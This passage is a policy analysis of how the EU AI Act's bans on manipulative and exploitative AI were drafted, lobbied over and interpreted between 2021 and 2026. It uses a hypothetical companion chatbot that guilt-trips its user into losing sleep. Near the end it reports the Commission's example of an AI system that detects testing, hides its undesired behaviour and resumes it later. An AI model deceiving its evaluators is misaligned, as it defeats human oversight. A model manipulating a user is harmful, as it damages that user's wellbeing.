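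A French jurist posted the full text of the leaked draft in hervecausse.info's *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021). Its manipulation ban covered AI that influences people "through choice architectures or other elements of user interfaces" and so causes them to behave, form an opinion or take a decision to their detriment. A choice architecture is the way an app or website arranges options, for example by ticking one in advance. The draft also banned AI that exploits people by using information or predictions about them to target their vulnerabilities, to their detriment.

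The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in the fifth trilogue in December 2023, and Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024, the date on the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets out the Commission's, Council's and Parliament's wording side by side. In the proposal's column below, "narrower" and "wider" mean relative to the leaked draft. In the last three columns, they mean relative to the proposal, which the Council and Parliament amended separately.

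| Condition | Leaked draft | Proposal, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique (manipulation ban) | "choice architectures" and other interface elements | "subliminal techniques" (narrower) | unchanged | adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (wider) | as Parliament (wider) |
| Purpose | none required for manipulation | "in order to" distort behaviour (narrower) | "objective" or "effect" (wider) | "objective" or "effect" (wider) | "objective" or "effect" (wider) |
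| Effect on the person (manipulation ban) | changed behaviour, opinion or decision | "materially distort" behaviour (narrower) | unchanged | adds "appreciably impairing" an informed decision, and a changed decision (narrower) | as Parliament (narrower) |
| Kind of harm | any "detriment" | "physical or psychological" (narrower) | unchanged | any kind (wider) | any kind (wider) |
| Degree of harm | no minimum | no minimum | no minimum | "significant" (narrower) | "significant" (narrower) |
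| Likelihood of harm | must happen | "likely" is enough (wider) | "reasonably likely" (narrower) | unchanged | "reasonably likely" (narrower) |
| Vulnerabilities (exploitation ban) | any, and "special circumstances" | "age, physical or mental disability" (narrower) | adds "social or economic situation" (wider) | adds that and "personality traits" (wider) | as Council (wider) |
| Ana's companion chatbot | Probably banned | Not banned | Probably not banned | Banned if "purposefully" manipulative and the harm is significant | Same as Parliament |

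### What the Commission cut before publishing

Under the proposal, the company that sells Ana's chatbot would have had two defences. Ana can see the guilt trip, so it does not work "beyond a person's consciousness", and nobody at the company trained the chatbot in order to distort her behaviour. The exploitation ban would not have helped her either, because it covered only vulnerabilities due to age or disability, and hers comes from having just moved.

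Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, concluded that the two bans might have little practical impact. Few sellers would admit to intending manipulation, and a seller could offer a general-purpose system and leave customers to configure it. Harm can also build up without any single event serious enough to prove. They wrote that a cynic might think the Commission "more interested in prohibitions' rhetorical value than practical effect". They thought its own examples, such as a talking doll that coaxes a child into increasingly dangerous games, bordered on the fantastical.

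No public document shows who, if anyone, persuaded the Commission to narrow the leaked wording, but there is older evidence of industry pressure. In 2018 the Commission appointed a group of experts to advise it on AI, and members later said that industry pressure led the group to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius put industry's share of the group at two thirds. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, says that nearly half of the 52 members represented businesses, and that nine of the academics and civil society members had funding ties to large technology companies. Counting those nine as industry would bring its share to about two thirds, which may explain the difference. But the episode concerned advice on AI in general, two years before the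 leak, and the Commission still proposed bans.

The Commission also had a good reason to narrow the leaked draft. An online shop might use software that learns which customers overlook a pre-ticked box for express delivery. Paying a few euros more than they meant to is a detriment to those customers, so the shop could have been fined up to 4% of its annual revenue, the maximum reported by EPIC (2021). The BBC's *Europe seeks to limit use of AI in society* also quoted experts who complained that the leaked rules were vague. The Commission could have solved this problem by setting a minimum level of harm, as lawmakers did later, but it instead limited the ban to techniques that hardly anyone uses.

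*Protecting Consumers from the Dark*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises Leiser's criticisms of the proposed wording. The narrower wording left out many of the designs that worry Leiser. Some designs change people's behaviour gradually, and Leiser doubts that regulators could trace a material harm to them. Under the leaked draft, a regulator would have needed to show only some detriment.

The published proposal was stricter than the leaked draft in one respect. The draft let the state manipulate people to protect public security, as long as a law authorised it and there were safeguards for others' rights. The Commission dropped that exemption from the manipulation ban before publishing the proposal.

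### Requests for a wider ban

The Commission invited feedback on its proposal in the summer of 2021. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Uuk, 2022) summarised the requests of consumer and digital rights groups and added two from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The final text met most of these requests at least partly.

| Request | Who made it | Final text |
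|---|---|---|
| Remove "in order to", so that regulators need not prove intent | BEUC, the European consumer organisation | Met, since an effect is enough |
| Remove "subliminal" and cover any manipulative technique | EPIC, Future of Life Institute | Mostly met, but with "purposefully" |
| Cover economic harm | BEUC | Met if the harm is significant |
| Take account of harm to groups | European Digital Rights (EDRi) | Met for groups of people |
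| Protect people with other vulnerabilities | EDRi, Amnesty International | Partly met |
| Cover harm to society | BEUC, Future of Life Institute | Not met |

Uuk objects to the word "subliminal" with the example of an AI system that infers from sensors that someone is thirsty and immediately shows them an advertisement for Coca-Cola. The person may not know that the system chose that moment, but the advertisement isn't subliminal because they can see it. On the definition Uuk cites, a subliminal image lasts less than 50 milliseconds. Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques so that the ban could cover such cases, although selling one drink would never cause the significant harm that the ban requires.

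These matches are uneven evidence of influence. The evidence is strongest for the wider list of techniques and the inclusion of financial harm. Campaigners asked for both in 2021, the Council left both out of its 2022 position, and Parliament put them in. By mid-January 2023, MEPs had recorded 18 meetings about AI with BEUC and 11 with EDRi, according to Schyns. Civil society groups also told Schyns that Parliament was more receptive than the Council. But the meeting records do not show whether anyone discussed manipulation.

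Lobbying is less clearly linked to the removal of the intent condition. BEUC asked for this change, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the same wording that summer, and the Council changed it six months before Parliament voted. Campaigners had found the governments in the Council less receptive than Parliament, so those governments may have been correcting a drafting mistake that several readers had pointed out.

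The same is true of social and economic vulnerability. The Future of Privacy Forum credits this change to Parliament's amendments, but the Council's 2022 position already included it, according to *Council of EU*, the European Commission's summary of that position. Members of Parliament had filed thousands of amendments by then, so the idea could still have started in Parliament. EDRi and Amnesty had wanted the ban to reflect the many other characteristics that EU law protects. The recital's mention of ethnic and religious minorities meets a small part of that demand.

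The request to cover harm to society failed, although Uuk had suggested two ways to limit it so that it would be easier to accept. Lawmakers could cover only harm to democracy, the rule of law and equality, or they could borrow the definition of systemic risk that the EU applies to very large online platforms. Parliament did not include societal harm in its own version of Article 5, so the Council did not have to remove it. The Council did resist similar wording elsewhere. The final Act names democracy and the rule of law among the things it protects, but later passages on risk refer only to health, safety and fundamental rights, which the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) describes as "in line with the Council's mandate".

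### What companies asked for

Google and Facebook both told the Commission in 2021 that the proposal did not make clear what counted as a subliminal technique. Their complaint was fair, since the proposal did not define the word. Uuk cites their submissions as evidence of broad agreement that the term was a problem, but notes that people disagreed about the solution. One possible solution was to write the 50-millisecond limit into the law, which would have confined the ban to cases that barely exist. Uuk does not report which solution either company preferred, so their complaint cannot be counted as a request for a narrower ban.

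Lawmakers gave Google and Facebook little of the clarity they may have wanted, leaving "subliminal" undefined and adding two more undefined terms. Franklin and colleagues had complained that Parliament's amendments mentioned personality traits six times without defining them. They wanted a definition, but negotiators removed Parliament's vague phrase "known or predicted personality traits", which narrowed the exploitation ban. Parliament's version would clearly have covered a system that picks out unusually trusting people and takes advantage of them. Under the final text, a regulator would have to use the manipulation ban instead.

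Schyns's report for Corporate Europe Observatory is the fullest account of corporate lobbying on the Act. It draws on documents released under freedom of information laws, about a dozen interviews and the meetings that members of the European Parliament had disclosed. By mid-January 2023, members had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI with 551 lobbyists. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of the meetings and civil society groups for 13%. Google had the most meetings, with 28, but the consumer group BEUC came second, ahead of Microsoft, which had 14.

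These figures are incomplete, as Schyns acknowledges. Only the members in charge of a bill for their political group have to report meetings, and some did so only after Schyns contacted them. Their assistants do not have to report any, although one assistant told Schyns that assistants and political advisers do the drafting. The Council is even harder to study because its diplomats do not have to declare meetings with lobbyists.

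Most of the requests that Schyns documents concern general-purpose AI, meaning models that other companies can build into many products. Google argued in a paper it gave the Commission that such systems are not high-risk in themselves. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which was chairing the Council, that the Act did not need a special section on them. The trade associations BusinessEurope and DIGITALEUROPE made similar arguments. None of these requests concerned the wording of the manipulation ban. Large companies probably had little reason to lobby on the ban at that stage, because it would hardly have affected their products, while rules on general-purpose AI would have affected almost all of them. Schyns published the report in February 2023, four months before Parliament adopted "purposefully" and "significant", so it can't show whether companies lobbied for those words.

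The report argued more broadly that technology companies had weakened the Act, and it described strict obligations for general-purpose AI as highly unlikely. The final Act does contain such obligations. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, and those whose models pose systemic risks must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The companies' most heavily documented campaign therefore won them much less than they had asked for. This fits the finding of Dür and colleagues that business often loses contested fights in Brussels, although the companies may still have made the obligations lighter.

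Schyns's best evidence of a change that affects Article 5 concerns the definition of AI. Every ban in Article 5 applies only to "AI systems", so a narrower definition limits them all. In 2022 the Council limited the definition to systems built with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based approaches, to distinguish AI from more traditional software (Council of the European Union, 2022). The final definition is closer to that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and under the recital it does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. The company that sells Ana's chatbot could try to use this by switching off the model whenever a user says good night and having the app send one of ten guilt-inducing messages written by a copywriter. It could then argue that no AI system had manipulated her.

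Critics such as Professor Joanna Bryson, whom Schyns cites, say Google had long argued for a narrow definition of AI. In September 2022, the US government sent the Czech presidency a paper that called the definition "over-inclusive", and the Council's ambassadors agreed on the narrower text two months later. The request and the timing match the change, which makes this the best-documented case of a narrowing that industry wanted. But Parliament also settled on a narrower definition than the Commission's, based on one from a US standards agency. Many people with no stake in the outcome also thought it unreasonable to regulate ordinary software as AI, so lawmakers might well have narrowed the definition without pressure from Google or the US government.

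### Conditions without a documented request

No one outside the EU institutions is known to have written the conditions that narrowed the manipulation ban after 2021. Parliament, where campaigners had their best access, added most of these conditions.

Parliament required that the system "appreciably" impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and that the person decide differently as a result. Both conditions closely follow the definition of material distortion in the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The requirement of a different decision also appeared in the preamble to the leaked draft, which referred to decisions that people "would not have taken otherwise". Lawmakers could therefore have taken these words from sources unrelated to lobbying on the proposal. Copying from existing law also has advantages, because courts have already interpreted the terms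 and companies' lawyers know them.

But the words are harder to satisfy in the AI Act than in the 2005 directive. The directive has no harm test, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that a regulator needs to show only that a practice could influence an average consumer's decision. Under the AI Act, the regulator must also show significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. A misleading countdown clock on a hotel website can break the directive, but the same clock run by an AI system would almost never break Article 5, because the guest loses little.

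The word "significant" was added when Parliament removed the limit to physical or psychological harm. The final ban therefore covers more kinds of harm than the 2021 proposal, but the harm must be more serious. Suppose an AI system deliberately uses a subliminal technique, and a pensioner loses €40,000 of savings as a result. The final text covers this, but the proposal would have covered it only if the loss also damaged his health. If the technique instead left a student mildly anxious for a fortnight, a regulator could have called that psychological harm under the proposal, but it would probably not be significant under the final text.

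Campaigners lost little from the higher threshold compared with the proposal, because few real cases involved subliminal techniques. They lost much more compared with what Parliament could have adopted, its longer list of techniques with no minimum level of harm. That version would have covered many everyday cases, including a chatbot that talks someone out of one night's sleep. It would probably also have covered a good deal of ordinary advertising, which is a reasonable argument for a threshold. Members of Parliament may have accepted the threshold in exchange for covering more techniques and more kinds of harm. The two centre-right and liberal groups, which held 61% of the recorded industry meetings, would probably have insisted on something similar. This account of the bargain is plausible, but no published document confirms it.

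The oddest addition is the word "purposefully". Campaigners had asked lawmakers to remove the need to prove intent, and both institutions did so by covering systems whose effect is to distort behaviour. Parliament then used "purposefully" to describe manipulative techniques in the same sentence, which gave companies some room to argue about intent again. The word suits industry, but it could equally have come from a lawyer in Parliament who wanted to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

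The change from "likely" to "reasonably likely" came from the Council. It looks minor, and nobody is on record as having asked for it. In the recital's exception for common and legitimate commercial practices, the words "common and legitimate" came from the Council's draft and the reference to advertising came from Parliament's. Advertisers had an obvious interest in this exception, but neither Uuk nor Schyns records a request from them.

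The last round of negotiations left little record of how the two sides merged their versions of the manipulation ban. In January 2024, the Council's presidency explained the final deal to national governments. Its summary of Article 5 covered facial recognition, emotion recognition and predictive policing, but not manipulation. Either the negotiators had already settled the wording or nobody considered it important enough to dispute.

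### Governments and the police exemptions

It is much clearer who narrowed the bans on police use of AI, because national governments did so openly in the Council's texts. The main dispute was over real-time remote biometric identification, software that recognises people at a distance as they pass, usually by their faces. The Commission had considered a moratorium on facial recognition in a leaked version of its 2020 white paper on AI, but left it out of the published one. Its 2021 proposal banned police from using real-time identification in public places, except to search for particular victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. For these uses, police would normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

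The Council's 2022 position narrowed the ban by widening these exceptions. It removed the requirement that a threat to life be "imminent" and added threats to health and to critical infrastructure. It also added other crimes with maximum sentences of at least five years. Its definition of "real-time" left out short delays, which the Commission had included to stop police from evading the ban. A police force could then have fed footage from a station's cameras into a system that named passers-by ten minutes later, and argued that this was not real-time identification.

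The governments did accept one tighter rule. Police who started using a system in an emergency would have to ask for approval without undue delay, and stop at once if the authority refused.

Parliament, by contrast, deleted all three exceptions and extended the ban to everyone, including private companies. It also proposed banning software that predicts who will commit a crime, most searches of recorded footage, and emotion recognition by police and border guards and in workplaces and schools.

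In the final deal, governments got most of what they wanted. The police exceptions remained, with more safeguards and limited reporting to the EU. The ban on emotion recognition shrank to workplaces and education, so a border guard may use such software on a traveller, subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The ban on predicting crime now covers only predictions based solely on profiling someone or assessing their personality, and does not apply to software that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime. Police may search recorded footage if they obtain approval no later than 48 hours after the search. Parliament did get the word "imminent" restored for threats to life, and short delays included again in the definition of real-time identification.

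This is much stronger evidence of influence than anything known about the manipulation ban. Governments vote on the law, so they can change it directly, and their drafts show the change at each step. In its note to governments, the presidency also described the outcome as a negotiated trade. It said the Council kept all its police exemptions from the rules on high-risk systems, such as permission to start testing them in real conditions without prior approval. In exchange, the Council had to let data protection authorities, or bodies that meet similar conditions, supervise police use of those systems. The presidency had a reason to make the deal sound like a success because it wanted governments to approve it, but the Council's and Parliament's earlier texts support its account.

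The Corporate Europe Observatory report lists the police exemptions among the results that followed lobbying by technology companies and the US government. The documents it publishes do not show a company asking for the exemptions, and interior ministries and police forces had their own reasons to want them. Companies that sell facial recognition software gained a market that Parliament's version would have closed. Some of them may have lobbied their own governments for the exemptions, but the Council's secrecy would make that very hard to discover.

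## How the EU ban was interpreted and amended from 2024 to 2026

The AI Act became law in August 2024 without settling how badly manipulation must hurt someone before the harm is "significant", or whether a chatbot that picks up manipulative habits in training uses them "purposefully". The European Commission had to explain such terms in guidelines, which let companies and campaigners argue about the meaning of words they could no longer change. In 2026 lawmakers reopened the text of the Act.

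### Who answered the consultation

The Commission invited comments from 13 November to 11 December 2024 and paid the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to analyse them. According to CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), industry organisations and the providers and deployers of AI systems sent 47.2% of the 383 replies. Civil society organisations sent 14.1% and citizens 5.74%.

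The true industry share was probably a little higher. ACT, a trade association for small app developers, described itself as a "non-profit trade association" in the box for respondents who fit none of the listed categories (*Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines*, ACT, 2024). One reply could also represent many organisations. AIOTI, an alliance that promotes AI and connected devices, answered for its whole membership.

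CEPS describes the respondents as significantly skewed towards industry, but this matters less because some respondents disputed industry's reading of the bans. Respondents could tick the elements they wanted the Commission to clarify. For the manipulation ban, 204 ticked the techniques, 193 significant harm and 185 distorted behaviour. For the exploitation ban, 166 ticked significant harm. These counts do not show what respondents wanted, since an advertiser hoping for a high threshold and a children's charity hoping for a low one would have ticked the same box. In the written answers, CEPS found that many respondents wanted ordinary marketing kept out of the ban and many argued that even minor harms could be significant for vulnerable people. It does not identify which groups took which side.

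Only 26% of respondents said they knew of a system that met every element of the manipulation ban, and some of their examples probably did not. One was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used Facebook data to target voters. It probably fell outside the ban because the ban requires significant harm to people, and any harm in this case was mainly to elections.

### The request for an intent test

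The clearest request for a narrower reading came from the Federation of European Data and Marketing (FEDMA), a trade association in Brussels. According to FEDMA's *Response to the consultation*, every prohibited practice "must require intent or gross negligence", the latter being a serious disregard of an obvious risk. (The published document labels its answers "draft feedback", so the version that the Commission received may differ slightly.)

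FEDMA argued that a company acting in good faith should not be found in breach of the law because of an unintended effect on one person. The worry is reasonable when fines can reach €35 million. For example, an online shop's software might keep recommending slimming products to a customer whose eating disorder nobody at the shop knows about. But the same test would protect the company behind Ana's companion chatbot, which learned to make her feel guilty for going to bed. Nobody at the company planned this, so a regulator would have to prove gross negligence, perhaps by showing that managers had ignored an engineer's warning.

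The Commission could not have granted the request in full, because guidelines cannot delete words from a law. The Act covers systems with the objective "or the effect of" distorting behaviour, wording that lawmakers had settled on before the final negotiations. FEDMA had a better chance with "purposefully", which describes the technique and which the Act does not define. The Commission could have read it as requiring that a person had the purpose.

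The European Commission chose the wider reading in its guidelines, defining purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to undermine people's free choices or that "objectively aim" to do so. It adds that the ban can apply whether or not the provider wanted the system to use such techniques, which a system can learn from its training data or from a training method that rewards it for replies people like. Ana's chatbot learned its guilt trips in much the same way.

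The guidelines contain a softer version of what FEDMA wanted. The Commission does not regard a technique as purposeful if the system's manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Authorities should also consider whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Together these passages work rather like an ordinary negligence test, under which a careful company would probably escape the ban but one that never looked for the problem would not. Article 5 contains no such defence for the manipulation ban, although recital 29 excuses companies for outside factors they could not control or foresee. The Commission had announced in its questionnaire that it would judge the likelihood of harm from the provider's point of view, so it may well have planned the defence before FEDMA replied.

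FEDMA also wanted the bans to apply only when very significant harm had happened or was very likely. It observed that practices meeting this threshold were probably already crimes under national law, which implies that its reading would have left the bans adding little to existing law.

### Requests and results

The table compares requests with the February 2025 guidelines. It draws on FEDMA's and ACT's replies and on AIOTI's *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024), which left the questions on the manipulation ban blank but answered one on the exploitation ban. The last three requests come from CEPS's summary, which does not name the respondents.

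| Request | Made by | Guidelines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require intent or gross negligence | FEDMA | No intent needed, but precautions can excuse incidental manipulation | Refused, with a partial defence |
| Require harm that is very significant, and past or very likely | FEDMA | Significant harm that is reasonably likely | Refused |
| Do not judge a practice by its effect on one person | FEDMA | Judge by the average member of the targeted group, or by the individual if the manipulation is personalised | Partly met |
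| Keep lawful marketing outside the ban | FEDMA | Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself | Mostly met |
| Count only intended uses | ACT | A system's objective can differ from its stated purpose, and an effect is enough | Refused |
| Define "subliminal techniques" precisely | ACT | A broad description with seven kinds of example | Met, but with a wide meaning |
| Give an operational definition of significant harm and list the types | AIOTI | Four main types and five factors, but no fixed threshold | Partly met |
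| Recognise temporary vulnerability | Unnamed | Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count, but loneliness does not | Partly met |
| Treat smaller harms as significant for vulnerable people | Unnamed | Accepted, especially for children | Met |
| Exempt financial systems that protect vulnerable clients | Unnamed | Lawful lending systems are outside the ban if designed to protect and support such clients | Met |

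On this evidence, the trade associations lost on the elements that would have narrowed the bans most. This is a little surprising, because Dür and colleagues' findings suggest that business does better on technical questions that Parliament does not decide. But they studied legislation, whereas here the Act's wording limited what the Commission could concede.

The associations' main success seems to be the treatment of lawful persuasion, which the Commission spends several paragraphs distinguishing from manipulation. A persuader is open about the attempt, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. A system persuades shoppers if it openly recommends products and lets them control the recommendations, but manipulates them if it secretly reads their emotions and offers expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Complying with other laws, such as data protection rules,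 also makes a company less likely to break the ban, which is a useful argument for advertisers, who already have to comply with those laws.

But the Commission had drafted the idea that lawful persuasion falls outside the manipulation ban before anyone replied to its questionnaire. The questionnaire, which ACT's published reply reproduces, included a draft reading of each ban, and its sentence on lawful persuasion reappears in the guidelines almost unchanged. The exception for common and legitimate commercial practices is older still, since it comes from recital 29. Advertisers would therefore score highly on preference attainment, but their replies probably influenced the detail and the examples at most.

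Lobbying more plausibly influenced the passage on lending. According to CEPS, some respondents wanted an exemption for financial systems that protect vulnerable clients. The Commission's draft reading of the exploitation ban did not mention lending, but the final guidelines exclude from the ban banking systems that lawfully use a client's age or economic situation, provided that they benefit the groups concerned. However, the Commission also consulted national governments and Parliament, either of which could have suggested the same thing. The exclusion is sensible, because a bank does not exploit a pensioner by considering his age to stop him taking on a loan he would not live to repay.

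ACT wanted a precise definition of "subliminal" so that the ban would not catch legitimate marketing or app features. The Commission answered with wording very close to the wide definition that Bermúdez and colleagues had proposed, but did not cite them for it. That definition also covers influence whose workings or effects people do not notice. The Commission's examples include diverting people's attention and altering their sense of time, neither of which requires an image that flashes too fast to see. A request for clarity can therefore lead to a wider ban than those asking for it want.

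The Commission also relaxed the causation requirement between the questionnaire and the final guidelines. The draft reading required a causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm, while the guidelines require only a "plausible" one. This helps regulators, since causation is probably the hardest element to prove.

### What the guidelines mean for a companion chatbot

The guidelines mostly strengthen the case against the company that sells Ana's chatbot. The company can no longer rely on having had no plan to manipulate users, unless it took real precautions against the guilt trips. Because the chatbot adapts to each user, an authority may consider its effect on Ana instead of its likely effect on an average person. The Commission also lists insomnia among the harms that addictive design can cause, and it treats lasting or frequently repeated effects as more serious.

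The European Commission does not count loneliness as a "specific social or economic situation" under the exploitation ban, because anybody can experience it. It adds that the manipulation ban may still cover systems that exploit lonely people.

The Commission's guidelines give an example of a companion app that the ban covers. It makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with possible harms including suicidal behaviour. The ban does not apply to another example, an app whose humanlike design makes it more engaging but which does not manipulate users in other ways or foster unhealthy dependence. Ana's chatbot seems closer to the first app, but an authority would still have to decide whether a year of lost sleep and neglected friendships amounts to significant harm. The guidelines list factors for that decision but no method for weighing them.

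The Commission also writes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and bring the highest fines. This gives companies a general argument for narrow readings, though lawyers commonly read punitive rules this way, so the principle does not necessarily reflect lobbying. The Commission also recommends precaution when the effects on children or other vulnerable people are uncertain, which gives authorities some support for a stricter approach.

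The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include an AI system that recognises when it is being tested, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The Commission notes that such a system escapes human oversight and that the ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely. The ban's other conditions would still have to be met. The easiest argument would be that the system deceived its testers into releasing it, which they would not otherwise have done, and that the release led to the harm. The example shows how far an undefined term such as "deceptive" can extend beyond shops, chatbots and advertising.

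### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and left alone

Nine months after approving the guidelines, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it later that month.

The amendment's main effect was to delay the rules for high-risk AI, which companies may sell if it meets requirements such as testing and human oversight. According to the European Commission's proposal, the rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council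 statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes this delay as the part of the amendment that lawmakers treated with the utmost priority.

The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds new points to Article 5 but does not change the manipulation and exploitation bans, which keep the words "purposefully", "appreciably" and "significant". The bans on emotion recognition and police use of facial recognition also keep their wording.

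The delay still makes narrow bans riskier for the public, because the high-risk rules are supposed to control some of the systems that a ban leaves out. Software that reads the emotions of call centre customers or the faces of travellers at the border is legal but high-risk, and most of the requirements for it now won't apply until December 2027. Most companion chatbots do not count as high-risk at all, so if the manipulation ban does not cover Ana's chatbot, the Act requires little beyond telling her that she is talking to a machine.

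### How lawmakers wrote the bans on sexual images

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines gave AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material as an example of significant harm under the exploitation ban. By March 2026, the Commission had told the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, meaning realistic fake sexual images of real people (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). In May 2026, the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* explained that systems that generate these images severely harm their victims but do not manipulate them into doing anything, while the manipulation and exploitation bans apply only when a system distorts someone's behaviour.

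The later reading is more faithful to the text. It also shows how a ban with several elements can miss a very serious harm even when nobody lobbied for the gap. A man who makes a sexual image of a colleague from her holiday photos may do her lasting damage without changing her behaviour.

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no new ban. According to Cuatrecasas, the Council added one in its negotiating position of March 2026, aimed at child sexual abuse material and at "nudifier" apps, which undress people in photographs. Parliament adopted an equivalent ban focused on intimate images made without consent. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* dates the Council's position to 13 March and Parliament's to 26 March. Agence Europe links the new ban to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On these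 accounts, the pressure to widen Article 5 came from a public scandal, national governments and members of Parliament.

According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the deal of 7 May prohibited three kinds of conduct. Companies may not sell AI systems for the purpose of creating such material or sell systems without reasonable measures to prevent its creation, and deployers may not use systems to create it. The final text keeps this structure but defines each part more precisely than either March position did.

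For adults, the ban covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". For child sexual abuse material, lawmakers used the definition in an existing EU directive and made no exception for consent. They also kept defences that national law allows, which could matter to companies that train software to detect such material. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission had called creating training images for that purpose legitimate, but under the new ban its legality may depend on the country.

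A company that advertises an app for undressing people in photos breaks the ban whatever filters it adds, because making such images is the app's intended purpose. A company that sells a general image generator breaks it if users can reliably get such images without significant technical changes and the company lacks adequate safeguards. If the generator has good filters and somebody retrains the model to remove them, the company has a strong defence. The case is harder if a user gets round the filters with a cleverly worded prompt, because a prompt is hardly a technical modification and the safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse. Editing a beach photo to brighten the sky is outside the ban because it does not increase the exposure of intimate parts.

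These conditions make liability depend on a company's fault, as FEDMA had wanted for the older bans. A seller must either intend the prohibited images or fail to take adequate precautions against them, and a deployer must use the system to produce them. The test for sellers is stricter on companies than a gross negligence test would be. The ban is still broad because it requires no proof of harm. A similarly worded ban on manipulation would let a regulator act against Ana's chatbot without proving what Ana had lost. The regulator could instead show that the chatbot's training made guilt trips a foreseeable and repeatable result and that the company had not adequately tried to prevent them.

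### Criticism of the reform

Campaigners had wanted a wider Article 5 for years, but they opposed this law. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with eight other groups including Access Now and Amnesty International, called the law a rollback and urged members of Parliament to vote against it.

Much of the criticism concerns how the Commission prepared the reform. EDRi objects that the Commission relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry, made too little use of the advisory forum that the Act provides for, and did not properly assess the reform's effects. It also describes intense pressure from industry and the German government to move AI in industrial machinery out of the Act's main rules for high-risk products. EDRi expects companies to learn that they can reopen rules they dislike before those rules apply. EDRi took part in the dispute and is not neutral,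 but the final law does contain the machinery change and the delays that it attributes to this pressure.

EDRi worries that the new bans, by contrast, are defined too broadly. It fears consequences for sex workers, sexual health information and security research, and expects companies to remove lawful material as a precaution. It also argues that a general-purpose system should not be illegal merely because somebody can misuse it. The final conditions on safeguards and technical modification address some of that concern, as EDRi partly accepts. People who want a ban to cover a harm can therefore have good reasons to ask for a narrower definition.

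Conversely, someone who wanted real deregulation could call the reform cosmetic, since the eight original bans survived word for word and lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules without repealing them. Companies must still assess some systems' effects on fundamental rights and register systems that they themselves have judged not to be high-risk, although the Commission had proposed deleting the registration duty and the final law reduces the information required. EDRi, by contrast, warns that lawmakers should not use a headline ban to make a deregulatory package look protective.

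Both criticisms are partly right, but about different parts of the law. The amendments gave companies selling high-risk software well over a year without most of the requirements, which has real financial value, but gave nothing to companies worried about the manipulation ban. The result partly fits the expectation that business does better when the Commission proposes to relax a law. Industry won the delays and the machinery change, while campaigners, now defending the existing rules, kept the registration duty in a weaker form.

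### The first review of the list

The Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of bans needs amending. The Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for its first review, as Bertuzzi reported, and published the result on 20 May 2026, after lawmakers had already agreed on the new bans. It identified a possible gap for child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and recommended no other immediate additions. *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (Smith, 2026) summarises the main finding as "no amendments are needed yet", which is fair for the rest of Article 5 but leaves out that gap.

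Under the Commission's demanding test, a new ban was worth considering only if a practice seriously undermined EU values or rights, no existing ban covered it, and other EU laws left a gap. The Commission gathered evidence from national governments, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents, but all three sources had weaknesses.

Most governments at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the bans, largely because they had applied for only three months. The consultation that summer drew 547 replies, including 150 from companies, 93 from associations and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed additional bans. The Commission assumed that everyone who skipped the question was satisfied with the list. That assumption is generous, because the consultation was mainly about high-risk systems and many respondents may have had nothing to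 say about Article 5.

The incident evidence could have been the most useful. The Commission sorted 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from an OECD database that draws mostly on news reports. It selected about 30% for closer analysis, and about two thirds of those, roughly 750, concerned practices that Article 5 already covered or that might deserve a ban. Counting how many of these the existing bans covered would directly measure hollowing out, but the Commission reported only that "part" of them appeared to be covered, that it lacked the information to judge some, and that a considerable number were not clearly covered. It avoided exact proportions because the database gives only brief summaries.

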